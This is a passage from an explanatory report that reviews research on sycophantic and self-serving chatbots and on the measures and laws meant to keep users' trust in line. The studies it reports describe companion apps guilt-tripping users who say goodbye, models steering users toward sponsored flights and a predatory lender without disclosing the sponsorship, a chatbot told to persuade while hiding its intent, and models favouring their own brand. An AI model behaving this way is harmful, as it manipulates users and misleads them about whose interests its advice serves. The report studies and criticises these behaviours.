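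The UK advice trial tested for harm more directly. Of GPT-4o's messages, 0.09% were potentially harmful, and without protection 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. None did, because the researchers had trained a smaller model on professionals' ratings of medical, mental health, career and relationship advice, and whenever it flagged a message, GPT-4o had to write another. ChatGPT users wouldn't have had this filter, so the trial shows that harmful replies were rare in short conversations with ordinary people, but not that the chatbot is safe to use without one. Instructions to be careful made no detectable difference to how often harmful messages occurred.

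The 0.09% figure also depends on the filter, because the researchers reviewed only the messages it flagged and would have missed any harmful ones it let through. In tests, the filter was 96% accurate at telling safe advice from harmful advice, but those tests left out examples on which the professionals had disagreed widely. The professionals' initial agreement was only slight to fair, even though they used written criteria. Users have little chance of noticing harmful advice if professionals often can't agree on what counts as harmful.

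Advice can also pass a harm check and still be unfair. A chatbot could tell the user who missed the wedding to stop apologising and spend time with people who understand them. This advice is polite, practical and unlikely to be flagged, but it ignores the bride's feelings. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the agreeing chatbot's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice. Yet when 500 people in a related study tried all three versions, 55% chose to continue with the agreeing one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

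## Self-serving tendencies in models and whether human-like cues amplify them

A chatbot's advice can also favour the chatbot itself or the company behind it, and users may be slower to notice this if the chatbot seems to care about them. Researchers have found such self-serving tendencies in games, ratings and shopping advice, but there is very little evidence on whether a human-like manner makes them more harmful.

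People use "selfish" or "self-serving" for at least three patterns:

- In a game, a model chooses the option that earns it more points at the other players' expense.
- In a judgement, it rates itself, its maker or products built on it above their rivals.
- In a conversation, it steers the user towards something that benefits its provider, such as chatting for longer or buying from an advertiser.

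A model can show one of these patterns without the others. A model that keeps its points in a game gains nothing if a user who missed a friend's wedding never apologises. But the company that runs the model might gain if the user spends another hour discussing the wedding with the chatbot instead of phoning the friend.

### Keeping the points in a game

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models on games that economists use to study cooperation. In one, the public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and decide whether to keep them or put them in a shared pot, without knowing what the others will do. The pot then doubles, and all four players get an equal share, including any who put nothing in.

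A contribution of 100 points becomes 200, so each player gets 50 of it and the contributor is 50 points worse off. If *k* of the other three players contribute, a player ends up with

50*k* + 50 points by contributing, or

50*k* + 100 points by keeping.

A player always earns 50 points more by keeping their points than by contributing them. But each player ends up with only 100 points if all four keep theirs, compared with 200 if all four contribute. If one player keeps while the other three contribute, that player ends up with 250 and the others with 150 each.

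Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. They ran each game 100 times per model. The table shows how often each model contributed in the public goods game and what share of 100 points it gave away in the dictator game, where a player decides how much to give to a partner who has nothing.

| Model | Contributed, out of 100 trials | Average share given away |
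|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 | 32% |

The reasoning version contributed less in every pair, but the drop varied widely. Claude's contributions fell only from 99 to 93, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning.

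The researchers also had GPT-4o break the decision into steps before choosing. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. In one trial, the last of five steps that GPT-4o generated was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The game's instructions hadn't told GPT-4o to ensure self-interest, so the extra steps may have introduced a selfish goal as well as more careful thought.

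They then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to be the whole group's gain over its starting points, with a maximum possible gain of 4,000. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate started at 57.5% and fell below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and o1 contributed somewhat more. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

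These results are weak evidence of a model's character, because points are worth nothing to a model and the instructions didn't say whose interests it should serve. Keeping the points is also the textbook answer to a public goods game played only once, so a model trained to solve problems may have kept them because it treated the game as an exercise. For the same reasons, GPT-4o's 96 contributions aren't much evidence that it would be considerate towards a user's friend.

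### Models from 2026

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones don't fit the idea that better reasoning makes a model more selfish. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

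Two pairs of models allow a fairly direct test of how reasoning affects cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time both with and without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. These differences are far smaller than those Li and Shirado found.

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across generations at OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose at Google from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI decline occurred mostly among its small, cheap models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the cheaper models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, whereas the most capable ones played only against fixed strategies. Most models cooperate more with a cooperative partner. The difference in opponents doesn't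 explain GPT-5 Nano's result, though, since that model cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated.

An average can also obscure how a model's cooperation changes from round to round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

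In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation and played either generously or exploitatively. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A "cooperative" face showed joy when both had cooperated and regret after the partner had taken advantage of the model, while a "competitive" face showed the reverse.

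Three older models, including GPT-4o, cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners who showed cooperative emotions and 43.6% with those who showed competitive ones. Emotion had no significant overall effect on the three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). They responded mainly to what the partner did, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. In the final round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but if the reputation was bad, its choice depended partly on the partner's face.

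De Melo and colleagues also tested the models in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for both players, so even a perfectly selfish player should cooperate. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, did so only about 60% of the time. This casts some doubt on the earlier research, because the older models' choices in other games may also partly reflect confusion about the rules.

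### Preferring oneself to a rival

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to put their own name next to "love" and "peace" and the rival's next to "hate" and "war". They did so for 87% to 98% of the words, depending on the pair.

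The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface, which lacks the standing instruction that apparently tells the model on the website that it is ChatGPT. Adding one line with the model's name brought the preference back. When the line falsely named the model as Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o favoured that rival instead. It also favoured "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up, when it was given that name.

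They also tested whether this affects decisions. In one scenario, an executive asks for an assessment of a job candidate who has praised one AI model and dismissed another. Under its own name, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When the instructions called it Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. The models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and medical chatbots. Telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced this bias.

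Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues rightly argue that they are large relative to the variation in a model's ratings, but an employer would be unlikely to notice a gap of 0.2 points between two candidates unless they were otherwise tied.

None of these experiments involved personal advice, and it isn't clear how a preference for GPT over Gemini would affect a judgment about a missed wedding. It could matter if the user asks whether to discuss the problem with the chatbot, a friend or a therapist, because the chatbot is then one of the options. But the experiments are weak evidence even for that case, since they compared AI models with each other and not with people.

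### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and adverts, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had 200 short conversations with each app, using GPT-4o to write most of the user's messages, and sent the goodbye after four exchanges.

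Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it told the user they were leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the chatbot as hurt. PolyBuzz gave such replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish; with it, the average is 31%. The audit also can't show that the companies intended the clingy goodbyes. Users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and a model trained on romantic fiction might produce a clingy goodbye without anyone asking for one. Flourish, however, shows that a companion app can avoid such goodbyes.

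In an experiment with 1,161 Americans, people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. The table shows what people did next.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
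| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them leave | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The most effective message aroused curiosity and expressed no feeling, while the most openly emotional plea was the least effective. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but guilt and enjoyment didn't. This fits badly with the idea that people stay because they believe the chatbot cares about them. But in a sample of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative message, 43% replied politely, much as they might to a person who wouldn't let them go.

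The experiment didn't measure trust or advice. Every version of Jessie was human-like, so the experiment can't show whether people would have left a less human-like chatbot sooner. Participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, and some may not have been in a hurry to leave. In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, so companies that use them to prolong a chat may lose customers.

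### Advertising and other conflicts of interest

Advertising gives general-purpose chatbots a conflict of interest too. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites OpenAI's February 2026 announcement about testing adverts in ChatGPT. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both say sponsored content should stay separate from ordinary answers and not influence them. US senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. Experiments on conflicts of interest therefore mostly test what could happen if a provider didn't keep adverts and answers separate.

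*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, but left the decision to the models. A user then asked for a recommendation when the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise similar one. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, about 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

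On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When users asked for a particular unsponsored flight, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and about 65% of the time they didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended sponsored flights less often than most of the models, but when it mentioned one to these users, it didn't disclose the sponsorship in nearly every case. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time.

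The researchers also examined what drove the recommendations by varying the commission and the user's wealth. If *P* is the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight, their equation is

log [*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = α + β × (*c*₀ − *c*₁) ÷ *w* + γ × *r* × *c*₁

where *c*₀ is the price of the cheaper flight, *c*₁ the price of the sponsored one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The constant α captures how readily the model recommends the sponsored flight whatever the amounts involved. A higher β means that the cost to the user counts for more, and a higher γ means that the company's commission does.

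Most models had a high α, and the cost to the user had some effect on their recommendations, but the size of the commission affected them much less consistently. This looks more like following a hint to favour certain airlines than pursuing profit. Wu and colleagues point out that models which nearly always recommend the sponsored flight have little room to respond to a bigger commission, so the evidence isn't conclusive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and found a baseline of 0.81, close to the original 0.86.

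In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether chatbots can steer people toward sponsored products. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of ebooks picked a book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which wasn't significantly higher than with the search page. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

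Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. A clear "Sponsored" label and an advance warning didn't significantly reduce the share who chose a sponsored book, which fell only to 55.5%. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 15% noticed a bias.

Users may not be able to rely on a drop in answer quality to detect advertising. An early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that instructing models to include adverts lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

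Choosing a book is very different from deciding how to treat a friend. A disappointing book wastes only an hour or two. Most people have no strong prior view about which unknown novel to read, but they do have views about their friends, which might make them harder to steer. On the other hand, readers can check a book recommendation against published reviews, and they can't check advice about an apology that way.

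### The amplification argument

Yuxuan Li, the first author of the study of public goods games, has connected its results to personal advice. Li warns that people who engage with AI emotionally may form a bond with it, and that it is risky to leave relationship questions to systems that act more and more selfishly. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models choose selfishly in games.
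2. The same disposition shapes the advice they give.
3. Human-like cues make people trust a chatbot's advice more.
4. People who trust advice more are more likely to follow it.
5. Therefore, human-like cues lead people to follow more selfish advice.

The claim about games was fair for o1 and is fair for GPT-5 Nano, but it is false for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperates more often than people typically do. The 2026 tests don't support the idea that models in general are becoming more selfish.

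The step from games to advice is the weakest, and "selfish advice" is ambiguous. It could mean telling the user to put themselves first, such as "You don't owe her a phone call." It could also mean advice that serves the model or its provider at the user's expense, such as "You don't need to phone her when you can talk to me." The games provide little evidence about the second kind. If they are evidence about advice at all, it is presumably about the first kind, because a model that keeps its own points might recommend that users keep theirs.

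There is no direct evidence that a model's choices in games predict its advice on ethics or relationships. Affonso's data give some reason to doubt that they do, since models that cooperated in other games demanded about as much in bargaining games as uncooperative models did. If a model's willingness to cooperate doesn't carry over from one game to another, it may not carry over to advising someone about a wedding, which is a much bigger change.

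*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used a design that could test this. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including dictator games, prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, mostly for real money. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either with no help or after a conversation with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

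The ordinary chatbot mostly gave arguments for what people were already inclined to do, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was about the same for moral decisions as for others. This is reassuring about polarisation, but the advice could still have been selfish, because choices would also converge if a chatbot persuaded generous people to give much less and left stingy people alone. To test this, researchers would have to compare how much people gave with and without the advice, and then check whether models that keep their points in games also talk people out of giving.

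People seem to follow selfish advice, as they did in the experiments by Landes and colleagues. But the researchers had asked for that advice, so the results don't show that a chatbot would offer it unprompted.

The two claims about trust are also less certain than they sound. Human-like cues have only a weak and uneven effect on trust, and people often follow advice from sources they say they distrust. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery and validation make unwelcome information easier to accept, and found none.

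A better version of the argument would start from the provider's interests rather than the games. Companies have reasons to keep people talking and to sell things to them, and most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested would favour a sponsor when given a gentle hint. This version doesn't require showing that a model has a selfish disposition, but it still depends on the claim that a human-like manner makes people more likely to go along with the resulting advice.

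### Effects on the model and effects on the user

A human-like cue could worsen the problem by making the model's advice more self-serving, or by changing how the user responds to advice that was already self-serving. Testing these two effects requires different experimental designs.

The best evidence on how human-like cues affect models is that models trained or steered to be warmer also tend to agree with users more. This can benefit a provider if agreement brings people back, but it isn't evidence that warmth makes a model favour sponsors or keep points for itself. The study of facial expressions by de Melo and colleagues is sometimes relevant, but it tested how a partner's emotions affect a model, not how the model's own emotional style does. If anything, friendly faces made the older models more cooperative.

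Names are a more surprising candidate for a cue that amplifies self-serving tendencies. In the experiments by Lehr and colleagues, a line that gave the model a name determined which AI it favoured. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also favoured "me" over "them" without being given a name, so the name seems to direct the preference more than create it. A useful experiment would test whether a chatbot called "Alex" rates advice from Alex above advice from the user's sister.

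When a user says goodbye, a chatbot's reply can be both a human-like cue and a self-serving act. "Please don't leave, I need you!" expresses a feeling and discourages the user from leaving. A designer could replace it with "Are you sure you want to exit?", which expresses no feeling but also delays people, though perhaps by less.

The most informative experiment on how users are affected would vary both the chatbot's manner and whether its advice is biased. No published experiment seems to do this with advice that favours the model or its provider. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) comes fairly close. It examines how human-like features and persuasion strategies affect willingness to donate, but a request for a donation isn't the same as biased advice. In the dispute experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone didn't detectably make the chatbot's agreement more persuasive,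 but the content flattered the user and had no immediate downside for them.

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues offers slight evidence that human-likeness alone does not make people more likely to choose sponsored products. A chatbot is more human-like than a search page, yet when both simply put sponsored books first, people chose them about equally often. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot actively persuaded them to. But the experiment did not test a persuasive search page, so it can't show how much of the chatbot's success came from its conversational manner and how much from its sales pitch.

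A proper test could use the wedding question. Half the participants would get a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. Within each half, some would get sound advice to phone the friend, and others would get advice to send an expensive gift from a sponsor. If warmth made people more likely to follow both kinds of advice, whether it did good or harm would depend on how often real chatbots are biased. It would be much more worrying if warmth mainly made people more likely to follow the advice to send the sponsor's gift.

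The test would need over 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who follow the biased advice, whereas Cheng and colleagues had about 200.

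## Measures meant to keep trust in line with the quality of the advice

Developers, users and lawmakers can try to stop people from trusting a chatbot's advice more than it deserves. They can change its human-like cues, make users more sceptical, improve the advice, or make it easier to leave the conversation and ask someone else. Telling people they are talking to an AI has done little in experiments, and warning them about sycophancy has lowered their trust without clearly changing their judgements. Changing what the chatbot says looks more promising, although the evidence is thin. Most of the laws now in force rely at least partly on disclosure.

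### Telling users that the adviser is an AI

Disclosure is supposed to affect trust by reminding people that the adviser is a program, so that they treat its advice with more care. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose issues that people rarely discuss, so that participants would be open to persuasion, and corrected factual errors in the messages. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

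Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The messages changed their support by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, the change was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label and 0.11 points larger than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though 92% of people who saw a label believed it. Given the margin of error on the comparison with no label, the AI label probably removed at most about a fifth of the messages' effect. The label did make a difference among older people, whose support changed about three points less with the AI label than with the human label.

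The word "expert" may have offset some of the scepticism that a plain AI label would cause, and a single message about college sports is very different from a conversation about a friend. But disclosure probably adds even less in a chatbot, because most users already know they are talking to an AI. The labels in the dispute experiment by Cheng and colleagues didn't protect users either.

Other research on labels is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people thought an adviser less competent after learning it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In another study, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. The evidence is clearer for labels on AI-generated images, which reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25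 standard deviations in the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. This makes sense because a picture is evidence that something happened only if somebody really took it, whereas a reason for apologising to a friend is equally good whoever wrote it.

Even when AI labels work, they can make good advice less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. An AI label is the same on sound and unsound advice, so it can lower trust overall but can't help users tell the two apart.

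### Making the chatbot less human-like

A developer could instead tone down the human-like cues. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with colder chatbots became less attached to them and slightly less reliant on them, but found them about as helpful as the friendlier ones. This approach helps with dependence but is less useful against bad verdicts, because agreement was no less persuasive in a neutral tone in the dispute experiment. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to work as an intervention.

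Toning down the cues could also do harm. People had the least moral trust in the cold, critical reply in that experiment, so users may be less willing to accept that they were wrong when a chatbot tells them without warmth. Some people may also not ask for help at all unless the chatbot has a gentle manner. Ferrario and colleagues mention users who find formal interfaces intimidating, and writers who think human-like chatbots can support people's autonomy or their recovery from trauma. But few of the 22 works they reviewed connected measured effects to specific advice for designers, so it's hard to say how many people would be worse off.

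Most people might not miss a chatbot's warmth much. In the research that included their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 Americans to describe a personal problem and rate how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from an AI or from someone close. Practical advice and new perspectives mattered about equally from both. Emotional support mattered much less from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. This average may not hold for people who have nobody close to ask, and they would probably lose the most from a less warm chatbot.

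A narrower option would be to remove only the chatbot's claims to have feelings and a life history. The chatbot would no longer write "it makes me sad just reading it", but could still write "torn between your savings and someone you love". Affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust in the Los Angeles experiment, which suggests that this change would do little to reduce trust, including misplaced trust. The best argument for it is probably that the claims are false.

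### Changing what the chatbot says

The chatbot's verdict affected people's judgements much more than its tone did, so the content of the advice is the natural thing to change. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, had 31 people discuss moral dilemmas with a chatbot that agreed with them, avoided challenging them or stayed neutral. The sycophantic replies made people more confident in their decisions but less open-minded. Participants felt supported but found the conversations unproductive. The neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking. With so few participants, these results are promising but tentative.

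Ibrahim and colleagues also compared agreeing and neutral chatbots in two larger one-session experiments. In one, with 391 people, the neutral chatbot gave less emotional support and left people less certain (by 0.39 standard deviations), but they rated its practical advice and new perspectives about as highly. In the other, with 592 people, those who had used the agreeing chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. Neutral replies may therefore leave people a little more willing to ask someone else, which is one of the few ways to check personal advice. However, the researchers did not measure whether people went on to have these conversations.

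Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with outright criticism, so it is less clear that neutral replies would lead to more apologies. In a one-session study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreement with neutral replies and found that agreement didn't make participants detectably worse at taking the other person's perspective. A chatbot may therefore have to raise the other person's point of view itself, not just stop agreeing, but no experiment seems to have tested the effect of that alone.

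The closest evidence comes from the ten-decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. The more sycophantic version did less to bring people with opposite leanings closer together. People converged more in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of arguments against their initial leaning.

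The number of questions the chatbot asked made no apparent difference to convergence. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a chatbot should ask questions before judging, because it has little to find out about a standard economic game when everyone has read the same instructions. In the wedding case, though, one question might reveal that the friend had offered to pay for the flight. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether a chatbot that says "I've only heard your side" makes people less sure that they were right.

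### Whether users would accept less agreement

Developers will hesitate to make chatbots less agreeable if users then leave, and the evidence on whether they would leave seems to conflict. When people tried agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the agreeing one, although those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though the difference was only borderline significant.

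Both results could be right. The first experiment compared a chatbot that agreed with users with ones that agreed less, while the second compared an ordinary, already fairly agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may like some agreement but not an unlimited amount. If so, a company could remove the most extreme flattery without losing users, but might lose some by making its chatbot strictly neutral.

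Developers have ways to make chatbots agree with users less. Anthropic identified ways that users push back against Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built practice conversations around them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave.

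A simpler method is to rephrase the user's statement as a question, so that "I was right to skip the wedding" becomes "Was I right to skip the wedding?" Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy increased with how certain the users sounded. Turning statements into questions before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. According to the UK AI Security Institute, messages about social relationships and hobbies drew more sycophancy than medical ones, so rephrasing may help most with personal advice. These tests measured the replies, not their effect on users.

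### Warnings and training for users

Ordinary disclosure leaves out the most useful fact, that the chatbot tends to take the user's side. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested more specific warnings. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

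The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each group differed from the group without a banner. None of the differences in the last two rows was statistically significant.

| Outcome | AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentions harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | no clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
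| Intention to return | no clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The data support this fairly well for willingness to repair. For feeling in the right, the contrast is weaker than the title suggests, because that measure fell by 0.09, close to the 0.11 fall in performance trust. Given the margin of error, the drop in feeling in the right could be as large as about 0.2, but even that would be a small effect for a warning that stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

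Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, so the results can't show whether the warning would also have lowered trust in a fair chatbot. If so, the warning makes people more suspicious without bringing their trust closer in line with the quality of the advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. People who were warned also felt just as understood by the chatbot. Another, simpler problem may be that a user who learns that the chatbot agrees with everyone has a reason to ignore its verdict but still doesn't know what a fair one would have been.

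Conlon and Schwardmann are more hopeful about users' ability to correct for sycophancy. In their model, people who know how much a chatbot slants its advice can adjust for it and still learn something. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leanings more than others did. They may have learned from experience to discount flattery, but frequent users probably also differ from other people in many other ways.

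Users can be trained to write prompts in ways meant to reduce sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, recruited 60 people with little experience of chatbots. In a series of survival scenarios, participants ranked their options alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer. Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. A second video taught 32 of them to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. The other 28 got general tips on writing clear prompts.

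After the sycophancy training, GPT-4o was much less likely to rank a user's wrong choices in the same positions as the user had. But it still included those wrong choices about as often as before, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The study was small and could have missed a moderate improvement. Both groups had also heard about sycophancy, so the study tested only the effect of the extra training.

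Getting a useful opposing case may be harder in a personal dispute than in a survival puzzle, where the model may have information that the user lacks. The user who missed the wedding could ask the chatbot to argue for the bride, but it would have to build her case from the user's account. The chatbot might infer that she was hurt, but it couldn't include the fact that she had kept a seat free until the last day unless the user had mentioned it.

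### What the law requires

China has detailed rules written specifically for human-like chatbots. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published them on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July, according to Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that they act on several links between a chatbot's manner and the user's behaviour:

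- Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them about their time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must not cater to users so excessively that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
- They must not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests.
- They must let users leave easily, without prolonging the conversation to stop them.

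The last rule appears to cover the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The rule on excessive catering comes closest to covering the sycophancy that researchers have studied, but it applies only when the consequences are serious, so one unfair verdict about a wedding is unlikely to break it. Fines are mostly between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is little for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

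It is unclear how much ordinary advice the Chinese rules cover. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and communication style and offer continuous emotional interaction. They exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. The rules clearly cover companion apps and probably don't cover a single question to a general chatbot. It is less clear whether they cover a general chatbot that a user has confided in for months.

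California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it was human. They must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. The definition could include some general chatbots, but none of these duties requires a chatbot's advice about a friend, for example, to be fair.

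The European Union's AI Act covers more chatbots but has lighter requirements. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes the Act as also requiring labels on AI-generated content. For text, however, visible labels are required only on material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which excludes private advice. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, but ordinary flattery would rarely meet that standard.

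Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change anyone's mind, since people have an interest in knowing whether they are confiding in a person. But disclosure shouldn't count as protection against bad advice.

### Whether the same rules suit every country

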